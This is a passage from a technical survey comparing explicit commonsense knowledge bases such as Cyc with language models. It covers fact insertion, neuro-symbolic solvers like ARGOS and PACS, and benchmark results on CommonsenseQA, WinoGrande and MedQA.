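Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the largest attempt to write down common sense for exact inference. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first large-scale database of commonsense knowledge. According to published figures, by 2017 it had about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules and facts, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. It has about eight times as many rules and facts as the English part of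 ConceptNet has triples, and they include general rules that a triple can't express.

Cyc's design addresses several of the problems above:

- Its language is richer than first-order logic, so its builders can write statements about what someone believes or hopes.
- Most of its knowledge is true only by default, and the system weighs arguments for and against a conclusion.
- It divides knowledge into contexts. Standing up and cheering is a sign of approval at a football game but not in a classroom, and the two rules can coexist because they belong to different contexts.
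- To make up for the slowness of such a rich logic, Cyc also keeps its statements in simpler forms, which many specialised reasoning programs can process quickly.

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc can reason in this rich logic in real time. Lenat founded Cyc, so the claim is not independent, and outsiders can't easily check it. Chaudhri and colleagues note that Cyc's owner restricts access, and that the open version, OpenCyc, contains only a small fraction of the knowledge base. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because Cyc is closed. Researchers have therefore had no simple way to run it on ComVE or CommonsenseQA and compare it with BERT.

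### A test that two rules would settle

Mitra and colleagues built a benchmark, Parent and Family QA, that comes close to a direct comparison between insertion and exact inference. Its questions are about who someone's parent, grandparent or sibling is, with four first names to choose from. They took the family relations from DBpedia and chose wrong options that differ from the right name by one or two letters, such as Johan, Johni and Joan for John. The test set has 9,254 questions.

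The supplied facts all have the form "The parent of X is Y". One of these sentences is enough to answer a parent question. The other questions require the grandparent rule or the sibling rule from the small family above, and the model has to learn both rules from examples. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.96 | 91.24 |
| RoBERTa | 78.36 | 93.40 |

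The gain of about 15 points is far larger than the gains on commonsense benchmarks, so an encoder can use inserted facts when the answer depends on them. But about 811 of BERT's answers and 611 of RoBERTa's were still wrong. Mitra and colleagues did not run a rule-based program, but one with the right parent facts should get every question right, since the questions came from those facts. Some of the encoders' errors may have occurred because the search, which selected ten sentences for each option, missed one that mattered.

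The encoders also did surprisingly well without any facts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This may be partly because the wrong options include unusual names such as "Johni", which a model can reject without any information about the family. The encoders had also been pretrained on Wikipedia.

Mitra and colleagues found sibling questions the hardest, and most errors were on sibling and grandparent questions, which require combining two facts. On the validation set, BERT scored 92.9% with a weighted sum over the facts and 89.8% when only the best-scoring fact counted. It scored 78.3% with extra pretraining on the facts but none in the input.

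They also report that adding facts turned 1,790 right answers into wrong ones. They don't say which questions this covers, but it can't be the test set, where BERT with facts made only about 811 errors. The best version of BERT made fewer than 1,500 errors on the test and validation sets combined, so the count probably includes training questions or comes from a weaker model. It is therefore a poor measure of how often adding facts causes wrong answers. In exact inference with simple rules like these, adding a true fact cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

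In the benchmark's printed example, the question asks for the grandparent of "John", while the relevant facts name John Radcliffe (died 1568), his father Robert, and Robert's father, also called John Radcliffe. A rule-based program could easily apply the grandparent rule, but only after the right John had been identified. K-BERT would instead have difficulty applying the rule, because its one-level sentence tree could attach John's parents to his name but not his grandparents.

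### Whether encoders learn the rules themselves

If a network could learn the grandparent rule from examples, it might not need a separate reasoning program. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested this in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* by training BERT from scratch on artificial triples, so they knew which facts it had seen. Each of six rules had its own training set, which contained the premises and 90% of the conclusions, and they tested BERT on the remaining 10%. The premises were not in the input at test time, so BERT had to rely on what it had stored in its weights. The table shows precision, roughly the share of the model's top guesses that were right. Its examples use ordinary words, but the real data used meaningless strings.

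| Rule | Example | Precision on unseen conclusions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.40 |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.28 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.21 |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.53 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.54 |
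| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep, and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

The grandparent rule is a composition, and BERT failed almost completely on rules of this type. It did better when Kassner and colleagues arranged the entities in groups whose members behave alike, reaching a peak precision of 76%.

The high score for symmetry is misleading because BERT had learned to treat every relation as symmetric, including those that followed no rule. When Kassner and colleagues added relations that were clearly not symmetric, BERT handled only 15% of the unseen cases correctly. Its inference is unsound by the standards of a rule-based system, because it derives conclusions that don't follow.

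They also tested models pretrained on ordinary text, using size comparisons like the one the elephant question needs. The models had to complete sentences about two countries with "smaller" or "larger". For 99 of 153 pairs, reversing the order of the names produced contradictory answers. For example, a model completed the sentences to say that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil. A single rule prevents this in a rule-based system. Kassner and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles seldom state such comparisons, although they always give a country's capital and neighbours.

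Exceptions were also harder for the network. In one test, a much smaller BERT memorised all the facts that fit a general pattern but only about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times in the training data, the model learned all the exceptions but lost about 10% of the regular facts.

With input insertion, the premises are in the model's input, so it doesn't have to recall them. In *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave BERT premises such as "A bird can fly. A raven is a bird." and had it fill the gap in "A ... can fly". They then reworded the premises automatically. The table shows the percentage of BERT's first guesses that were right, before and after training on this kind of deduction.

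| Premises | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 13.2 | 99.7 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 20.0 | 64.7 |
| Paraphrased | 11.8 | 51.0 |
| Paraphrased with more varied sentence structure | 5.8 | 0.6 |

The near-perfect score depended heavily on the wording used in training, but faulty rewording caused some of the drop. One of the paper's examples turns the premise into "A raven is a fowl", which is false. A rule-based system would do no better here, because it would return "unknown" if one premise mentioned birds and the other fowl, unless it had a rule connecting the words.

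BERT's failure on negation is harder to excuse. In another version of the task, BERT judged whether a conclusion was true or false and scored 94.7%. When Yuan and colleagues added "not" to the conclusions, which reversed the right answers, the score fell to 9.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so BERT was mostly giving the same answer as before. The training also erased other knowledge. The version that scored 99.7% kept only about 6% of the knowledge they tested with ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

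These results are for small encoders from 2018 and 2019. Newer language models write out intermediate steps before answering, so the conclusion of one step is in the input for the next. This removes the main obstacle in Kassner and colleagues' test, where BERT had to combine two remembered facts at once. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B reached 97% on a version of ProntoQA, a benchmark of artificial chains of deduction, when the majority of 20 answers to each question was used. Much stronger models have appeared since Mistral 7B. But even a model that always reasons correctly gives no logical guarantee, because nothing outside the model checks its steps.

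### A language model for the facts, a solver for the reasoning

In hybrid systems, the language model handles wording and missing facts while a program controls the reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an early one for questions about family relations. GPT-2 writes the next step of the reasoning as a sentence, and a second model replaces that sentence with the most similar fact in the knowledge base. Each fact must start with the person named at the end of the previous one. For example, the system can go from "Ashley's daughter is Lillian" to "Lillian's brother is Nicholas" and conclude that Nicholas is Ashley's son.

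On questions that required longer chains than those in the examples, this system's accuracy was over 25% higher than that of larger models that wrote out their reasoning freely. Every fact in the chain comes from the knowledge base, but the system doesn't check that the chain proves the conclusion, so people had to judge that afterwards.

ARGOS, the system that Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues designed, uses an actual logic solver. It answers true-or-false questions that lack a fact the solver needs. For example, a children's text explains that the arctic fox is brown in summer and white in winter, and the question is whether its coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The solver alone returns "unknown", because the text doesn't mention that white surfaces reflect light. ARGOS proceeds as follows:

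1. The solver checks whether the known statements prove or disprove the question. If they do neither, it returns a list of everything they do settle, such as that the fox turns white in winter.
2. The language model answers the question five times. If enough of the answers agree, ARGOS accepts that answer. At first all five must agree, and the threshold falls with each round.
3. Otherwise, ARGOS picks one or two statements from the solver's list, and the language model writes a conclusion that would follow from them, such as that a white fox reflects the sun.
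4. The language model scores the new rule for whether it is common sense and whether it is relevant. If both scores are above 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule and starts again.

In the fox example, two more rules lead to the conclusion that white doesn't absorb the sun, so the solver returns "false". The table shows accuracy in percent with Llama 3 8B as the language model.

| Benchmark | Solver alone | Majority of 20 model answers | ARGOS |
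|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic problems written by people) | 43 | 71 | 81 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50 | 69 | 76 |
| QUAIL (reading comprehension) | 53 | 68 | 82 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 35 | 81 | 83 |
| ESNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 49 | 96 | 96 |
| ProntoQA (artificial deductions) | 50 | 95 | 97 |

The solver alone did no better than guessing, partly because Cotnareanu and colleagues had removed necessary information from the logic benchmarks. The comparison with the majority vote is more informative. On CLUTRR, with a larger Llama model, ARGOS corrected 112 answers that the vote got wrong and got 35 wrong that the vote got right, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Cotnareanu and colleagues also reconstructed CLUTRR's full set of family rules and found that the added rules never led the solver to a different answer.

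These accuracies also depend on a good translation into logic. Claude Opus 4 translated the texts that had no official logical version, and Cotnareanu and colleagues filtered out the failed translations. When they kept them, accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on QUAIL.

ARGOS assumes that people agree on what is common sense. If they do, the choice of added facts can't change the answer. Should one set of facts prove a statement and another set disprove it, the two sets would contradict each other, and they couldn't both be common sense. But many everyday questions have no agreed answer, such as whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. In their later paper, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues therefore define the probability of a statement c as the share of people who would conclude it:

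AP(S, c) = E_R[ 1[ S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c ] ]

S is the information in the question, R is a person picked at random, and L(R) is everything that person believes. The inner bracket is 1 if S and those beliefs together prove c, and 0 otherwise. E_R is the average over all people. The PACS system estimates this average by having a language model add different sets of beliefs. After each addition, the solver checks whether the question is settled. If 14 of 20 completed sets prove c, the estimate is 0.7 and the answer is "true".

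On a version of FOLIO, PACS scored 88% with Llama 3.3 70B, against 82% for a majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model trained to reason before answering. The researchers had changed some words in FOLIO so that, for example, one sentence mentions a professor and another a teacher. The solver then needs an extra rule that the two are the same, as with fridge and refrigerator, and the language model supplies it. PACS's weakness is that it samples beliefs from a language model, and nobody has checked whether they vary as people's beliefs do.

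In these hybrids, the solver's logical steps are still exact, but the premises are only as reliable as the model that wrote them. If the model adds a false rule, the solver can produce a valid proof of a false conclusion. ARGOS can also accept the model's vote without any proof. When there is a proof, though, users can read every assumption in it and reject any that are wrong, which input insertion doesn't allow.

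### The trade-offs

Input insertion keeps the knowledge base but drops the rules of inference. If parent(Ada, Ben) is deleted from the small family, the program no longer concludes that Ada is Dan's grandparent the next time it runs. An encoder with inserted facts may give the same answer as before, and some graph-based models barely changed their answers when researchers corrupted nearly every fact. However, the encoder can answer even when the knowledge base is missing a needed fact. The table compares exact inference, an encoder with inserted facts, and the same encoder alone.

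| | Exact inference | Input insertion | Encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every answer follows from the stored facts and rules | None, even when the right fact is in the input | None |
| Coverage | Only what the facts and rules entail; otherwise "unknown" | Always answers, from pretraining plus any facts the search finds | Always answers, from pretraining |
| Wording | Needs an exact match with the base's own terms | The encoder tolerates some rewording, but the search needs a match | Tolerates some rewording |
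| Exceptions | Contradictions, unless the system has default rules | The encoder may or may not give an inserted exception enough weight | Learns frequent exceptions and often misses rare ones |
| Cost | People write the facts and rules; inference is cheap for simple rules and can run forever in first-order logic | A search for each question and a longer input | The cheapest to run after pretraining |
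| Inspection | A full proof for every answer | Users can read the inserted facts but can't tell which ones affected the answer | Users see only the answer and its score |
| Updating | Changing a fact changes every conclusion that depends on it | Changing a fact is easy, but the answer may stay the same | Needs more training, which can damage other knowledge |

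## Inserting facts into large language models

Large language models can use facts in the prompt without fine-tuning. They can also write the facts themselves, which removes the need to match words to graph nodes. But they have already learned far more than BERT had, so supplied facts help them less. An early sign of this came in 2019, when retrieved text that raised BERT's accuracy by up to eight points changed RoBERTa's by about one point in either direction.

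### Graph facts in the prompt

*KnowGPT* (2023) describes a system that looks up facts in a knowledge graph and puts them in a prompt for GPT-3.5. Its tests include CommonsenseQA, with ConceptNet as the graph. A later account of the system, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025), compares three ways of writing the facts: bare triples, sentences, and a description of the graph. In one CommonsenseQA example, GPT-3.5 answered correctly when given sentences but struggled with the other two formats. Bare triples worked best for questions that need only one fact.

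Adding more facts can also lower accuracy. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) reports a story-completion test in which the largest models were nearly perfect without added facts. The smallest models had room to improve, so the researchers added triples about word senses and named entities to these models' prompts. Accuracy fell significantly when they included all the triples for both the worked example and the story. This is another case of knowledge noise, though triples about word senses may have been the wrong kind of fact for this task.

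To measure how much added facts help, researchers also need a fair score without them, and the wording of the prompt can distort that score. Canedo, who had tested six large models with mismatched triples, also ran them with no facts. They scored an F1 of 0.299 under a permissive prompt, which let them use their own knowledge, but 0.035 under a strict prompt, which told them to use only the supplied facts. Canedo had first compared models given facts and the strict prompt with models given neither. Facts then seemed to hurt on questions that need three or four triples, a finding Canedo later retracted. Using the strict prompt both with and without facts overstates the benefit of facts, because it stops the model without facts from using its memory. With the permissive prompt in both cases, facts raised F1 from 0.299 to 0.627.

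### Generated-knowledge prompting

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the knowledge graph with a language model. Their method has two steps:

1. GPT-3 writes statements about the question. Its prompt contains an instruction, five worked examples written by people, and the new question. Each example pairs a question with a statement that makes the answer easy to work out but doesn't give it away. For "penguins have ... wings", the statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. GPT-3 writes 20 statements for most questions, and the program discards repeats and empty ones.
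2. A second model, the inference model, answers the question once on its own and once with each statement placed in front of it. The program then picks the answer that received the highest probability in any of these runs.

In symbols, the score of answer a to question q is

score(a) = maxₘ p(a | kₘ, q), for m = 0 to M

where k₁ to k_M are the statements and k₀ is empty. The probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 in each run. For example, one question asks for the missing number in "the word children means ... or more kids". On its own, the inference model gave "one" a probability of 0.37 and "two" 0.35. After the statement that the word "child" means one kid, it gave "two" 0.91, so "two" won.

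This is the parallel-max rule that Mitra and colleagues tested with BERT, but here it needs no fine-tuning. Its weakness is that one confident run decides the answer, even if the statement behind it is false. Still, on QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options, it scored about two points higher than adding or multiplying the probabilities from all the runs.

The table shows development-set accuracy in percent. T5 has 11 billion parameters, and UnifiedQA and Unicorn are versions of it fine-tuned on question sets. In NumerSense, the model fills in missing numbers, and in CommonsenseQA 2.0, it judges whether statements are true. GPT-3 wrote the random sentences without seeing the question.

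| Benchmark | Inference model | Question only | Random sentences | Generated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense | T5 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 | 39.9 | 21.8 | 47.3 |
| QASC | T5 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 58.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Unicorn, fine-tuned | 69.9 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| QASC | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |

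The random sentences serve as a control, which most K-BERT-style experiments lacked. Generated statements clearly beat them in five of the six rows, so the content mattered in those rows. The exception is the fine-tuned model on CommonsenseQA, which answered two more of the 1,221 questions correctly with generated statements and three more with random sentences.

The generator had to be large to improve accuracy. On NumerSense, statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 improved T5's accuracy by 10.5%, statements from a 6.7-billion version improved it by 5.0%, and statements from the two smallest versions made no significant difference. Adding GPT-3's statements to its own input also improved its accuracy by 9.0%. GPT-3 must already have held that knowledge in some form, so prompting helps partly by having the model generate relevant knowledge before it answers.

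Statements generated for the question also helped more than text retrieved from a loosely related source. On the core NumerSense test set, generated statements raised accuracy by 9.0 points, while sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts raised it by only 0.2. The result was the opposite on QASC, where each question comes with the facts people used to write it. T5 reached 76.9% with those facts, compared with 58.3% with generated statements.

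Liu and colleagues also had two experts label statements that had changed an answer, without telling them whether the change was for better or worse. The experts judged 83% of the statements factually correct. They rated 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer as helpful. Of those that had made a right answer wrong, they rated 39% as harmful but 21% as helpful, so even a statement that looks useful to a person can mislead the model.

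These baselines are uncertain. Without any statements, GPT-3 got 71.6% on the CommonsenseQA development set with a few worked examples in the prompt, while *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* lists it at 53.9%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the gap is wider than the gain ConceptNet gave any of the encoders in Bian and colleagues' tests.

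### Commonsense on Demand

*Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) applied the same idea to inference problems, in which the model classifies whether a premise supports a hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one problem, the premise describes a woman with a very big grin and the hypothesis is that she has been shot. The missing knowledge is that people who have been shot don't usually grin.

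They took 2,000 problems each from SNLI, which uses short image captions, and ANLI, which people wrote specifically to defeat language models. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b with three prompts:

- P1 asks the model for the commonsense knowledge that links the premise to the hypothesis.
- P2 gives the model the problem and the statement from P1, and asks for the label.
- P3 asks for the label without a statement, followed by a one-sentence explanation.

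Each prompt included three worked examples, and they ran the procedure five times. In a fourth setting, the hybrid, another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates how helpful the statement is from 1 to 10. The hybrid uses the P2 answer if the rating is high enough and the P3 answer otherwise. They chose the cut-off, 8 or 9, on 500 problems from each dataset and applied it to the other 1,500. The table gives accuracy in percent.

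| Dataset and model | No statement (P3) | Statement always added (P2) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama | 69.53 | 65.94 | 73.41 |
| SNLI, gpt-oss | 76.84 | 79.17 | 85.34 |
| ANLI, Llama | 63.25 | 63.84 | 67.12 |
| ANLI, gpt-oss | 68.61 | 66.77 | 73.46 |

Always adding a statement helped in two cases and hurt in two. The effect depended mostly on the correct label. On SNLI, gpt-oss's accuracy on contradictions rose from 47.5% to 69.0%, while its accuracy on neutral problems fell from 95.8% to 73.9%. Without statements, both models tended to answer "neutral", and adding one made them more likely to choose entailment or contradiction. This helps when there is a contradiction, but it can also cause errors. In one problem, a woman helps a girl with an experiment, and the hypothesis is that a mother is helping her child. The model wrote that mothers typically help their children, and then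 wrongly chose entailment.

The hybrid gained between 3.9 and 8.5 points over P3, but the judge's prompt included the correct label, which a real system would not have. In the mother and child example, the judge could use the label "neutral" to give a low rating to any statement that supported a different answer. Jayaweera and colleagues describe the setting as an approximation of an oracle and acknowledge that such ratings are usually unavailable in practice. The gains therefore show how much perfect or nearly perfect selection might help, much like the 66% ceiling that Chan and colleagues calculated for graph encoders, but they don't show that a system can make that selection.

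The same judge also produced the paper's factuality scores, which count a statement as correct only if it is rated 9 or 10. By this measure, 64% of gpt-oss's statements and 44% of Llama's were correct on SNLI, and both models did worse on ANLI. These figures probably understate how often the models wrote something true, because a true but unhelpful statement counts as wrong. P2 and P3 also define the three labels in different words, which could account for part of the difference between P2 and P3.

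### CommonWhy

To write the "why" questions in CommonWhy, Toroghi and colleagues started from general rules, such as one about who needs a visa to attend an event abroad. They had GPT-5.1 write more such rules and kept only those that two people both accepted. They then filled the rules with entities from Wikidata, relying on the knowledge graph for facts because large models produce made-up details about obscure entities.

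Most questions in earlier tests of this kind have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can guess. Here the model has to name a cause, and GPT-4o judges whether its answer matches any of the accepted ones. A valid cause that the annotators missed would count as wrong. Three other models scored well below GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's o3, and adding a method called KGR to GPT-5.1 changed little:

| Method | Little-documented entities | Well-documented entities |
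|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 43.4 |

With KGR, the model drafts an answer and then corrects its claims against the graph. This raised GPT-5.1's score by 1.8 points on well-documented entities and lowered it by 0.9 on the others, where the graph has fewer facts to check against. Correcting the dates in a draft doesn't make it right if it gives the wrong kind of reason, which may be why KGR helped so little. All five models included unsupported claims in answers that GPT-4o had judged correct.

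Each question comes with the Wikidata facts and the general rule needed to answer it, but Toroghi and colleagues did not report testing the models with either in the prompt. Such a test would show whether the models fail because they lack the facts or because they don't identify which facts matter.

### Current scores and the limit set by the labels

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 200 questions each from CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande. In WinoGrande, the model must use everyday knowledge to choose which of two candidates fits a gap in a sentence. Scores are in percent, and "reasoning" means the model could think before answering.

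| Model | CommonsenseQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, no reasoning | 86.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna, no reasoning | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 84.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 90.5 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| People | 88.9 | 94 |

The human scores come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, which are Talmor and colleagues' paper for CommonsenseQA and *WinoGrande* (2019) for WinoGrande. The best model at the time scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, and GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). With 200 questions, a score of 90% is uncertain by about plus or minus four points, so Qwen with reasoning is level with people on both benchmarks. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 6 points on CommonsenseQA and 19 on WinoGrande,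 without any outside facts. The GPT-6 models might also score higher with reasoning.

Some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions in the benchmark. *VarBench* (2024) lists 29 of them in CommonsenseQA. One describes a thin film that seemed fragile and asks what it really was. The right answer is "indestructible", but the wrong ones include "durable", "unbreakable" and "indestructible" again. If these 29 are among the 1,221 development questions, as their numbering suggests, a model that answered every other question correctly and guessed on these would score about 98%.

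By that count, Qwen is still well short of the limit. About 5 of its 200 questions would be faulty, which would explain perhaps 4 of its 19 errors. But the list of faulty questions may be far from complete. Talmor and colleagues' human score combines the answers of five people, so careless errors should mostly cancel out, but the group still disagreed with the label on 11% of the questions. The real limit is probably between 89% and 98%, and the best score in the table is already in that range. For WinoGrande, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that language errors in the questions make the task harder, though it found none in the answer options. Qwen's score on WinoGrande is three questions below the human score.

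Other tests leave more room for improvement, such as *BrainBench* (2026), where the best score in March 2026 was 80.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 70.7%. The models were right 95% of the time on questions about scale and growth, but only 40% of the time on the two hardest types. The older GPT-4o got every question wrong in some categories, including "implicit physical constraint" and "wrong vantage point". Judging by their names, these categories seem to require a model to notice which familiar fact applies, and a graph lookup is unlikely to help with that.

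A gain on the older benchmarks may also mean little for other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four commonsense benchmarks, including WinoGrande, and on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. They checked whether the benchmark scores predicted a model's results on the eight tasks better than its size and its scores on unrelated tests did. The improvement was strong and consistent for only two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about the plausibility of physical events. Repairing or rewording the benchmark questions did not improve the predictions.

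### Reading a gain when few errors remain

Gains in percentage points look smaller as accuracy rises, so it helps to ask what share of the errors the facts removed. If accuracy goes from a₀ to a₁, that share is

(a₁ − a₀) / (L − a₀)

where L is the highest score that the labels allow, or 1 if they are all right. For BERT on CommonsenseQA, ConceptNet sentences raised accuracy from 63.6% to 67.9% and removed 12% of the errors. For ALBERT on ComVE, Synonym triples raised it from 96.0% to 96.7% and removed 17.5%. By this measure the smaller gain is the better one, but it rests on seven items. A share of a small number of errors is a very noisy figure.

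The net gain also hides the answers that the facts spoil. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the facts correct, and h the share of right answers that they turn wrong. Then

a₁ = a₀ + r(1 − a₀) − h·a₀

The facts help only while the model's initial accuracy a₀ is below r / (r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers they correct and h is the share of right answers they spoil. A strong model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose, so facts that help a weak model can hurt a strong one. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) reports that when ChatGPT wrote down relevant knowledge and then answered CommonsenseQA questions again, it corrected two of ten wrong answers and spoiled one of ten right ones. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is 67%. A model that started at 86.5%, like GPT-6-Sol, would gain 2.7 points and lose 8.7, for a net loss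 of 6.

Counts out of ten are far too small to trust, and a stronger model would probably be harder to mislead. The formula still explains why statements did the most damage on neutral problems in Jayaweera and colleagues' results, since gpt-oss had almost all of those right. Facts help a strong model only if they rarely spoil its right answers. At 90% accuracy, facts that correct a fifth of the errors give no net gain if they spoil more than 2.2% of the right answers.

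### Questions for which facts still help

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, ran the clearest test of when supplying facts helps. They used multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA and PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and genes. GPT-4.1 matched terms in the question to the graph, wrote a query, and corrected it up to twice if it failed. The model under test then answered with the results in its prompt. They repeated this with a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, which no model could have seen in training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

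| Model | MedQA, no facts | MedQA, graph facts | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that the public graph made no measurable difference to any of the four models, even the weakest, although 82% of the queries returned something. With the invented facts, all four went from guessing to nearly perfect. In a pilot with eight questions, facts had seemed to help weak models by 25 points and hurt strong ones by 12.5, but the effect disappeared with 200 questions.

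The two halves of the table also differ in difficulty. The questions about invented facts need only a lookup, and in a related test a program with no language model answered all of them correctly. MedQA questions describe a patient and also require judgement, so the lack of improvement on MedQA doesn't prove that the models had learned every relevant fact.

Models can also sometimes get recent facts right without being given them. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models which drug treats a given condition, using 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models' training data ended. Without the graph, the models got about 84% right, because drug names contain clues to what the drug does. They consistently failed on only one drug, which treats a rare blood cancer and has an uninformative name.

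For commonsense questions, there is stronger evidence that graph facts help when the entities are rare. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) rewrote 3,300 questions and claims to be about obscure people and places. For example, a question about whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met as presidents became one about two little-known council members. The reasoning is the same, but the models, including OpenAI's o1, made many more errors and invented facts. *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025) let large models explore the graph step by step on the same dataset. Their accuracy was substantially higher than with written-out reasoning alone, counting only the questions the system managed to answer.

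The evidence for private knowledge is indirect. The invented graph stands in for a hospital's or company's own records, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave testing on a real private graph to future work. *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs via LLM Planning* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini, without access to the graph it was asked about, reached an F1 of only 0.28 on one-step questions. This kind of knowledge differs from what is usually called common sense, which most adults share and which is neither private nor new. Local customs, such as what guests bring to a party in a particular town, might be an exception, but none of these experiments tests them.

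## Arguments for and against keeping an explicit knowledge base

People who argue about explicit knowledge bases often want different things from them. Some care about accuracy. Others want guarantees, so that users can check whether an answer follows from approved facts. The work of building the knowledge base and keeping it correct matters most to those who would have to do it. Evidence about one of these concerns seldom settles the others. For example, a model that scores 97% on ComVE may still get the next question wrong, and a valid proof from Cyc doesn't show that Cyc would do well on ComVE.

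### Language models as knowledge bases

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) argued in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that a pretrained model might replace a knowledge base. A knowledge base needs a schema (a fixed list of relations) and people or error-prone programs to fill it with facts. A language model learns from raw text and can be queried about any relation. If it also recalls facts about as well, there is no need to build and maintain a knowledge base. This argument concerns accuracy and maintenance, and provides no guarantees about the model's answers.

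The LAMA (Language Model Analysis) test counts a fact as known if the model correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ...". The models were not fine-tuned, and the test included only single-token answers. For comparison, a program extracted triples from Wikipedia sentences known to state the facts, with help matching names. A simpler baseline always gave the most frequent answers for each relation. The table shows the percentage of first guesses that were right, averaged over relations.

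| Facts | Number | Most frequent answer | Extracted knowledge base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Wikidata, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| Wikidata, all 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet, 16 relations | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |

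BERT-large roughly matched the extracted knowledge base on the Wikidata facts. It was excellent on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, and poor on relations where a head can have many tails. But the extracted knowledge base was a weak baseline, since a lookup in Wikidata itself would have answered every question. The result suggests that BERT could replace a program that extracts facts from text, but not that it could replace a graph that people have curated.

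The ConceptNet score of 19.2% understates what BERT knows, because ConceptNet lists only some of the true tails. For "Birds have ...", BERT's first guess was "wings", while the expected answer was "feathers". For "A pond is for ...", it guessed "swimming", while the expected answer was "fish". Petroni and colleagues also warned that the score could overstate BERT's knowledge, since BERT may have answered correctly after learning only which words tend to occur together.

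### Answers that change with the wording

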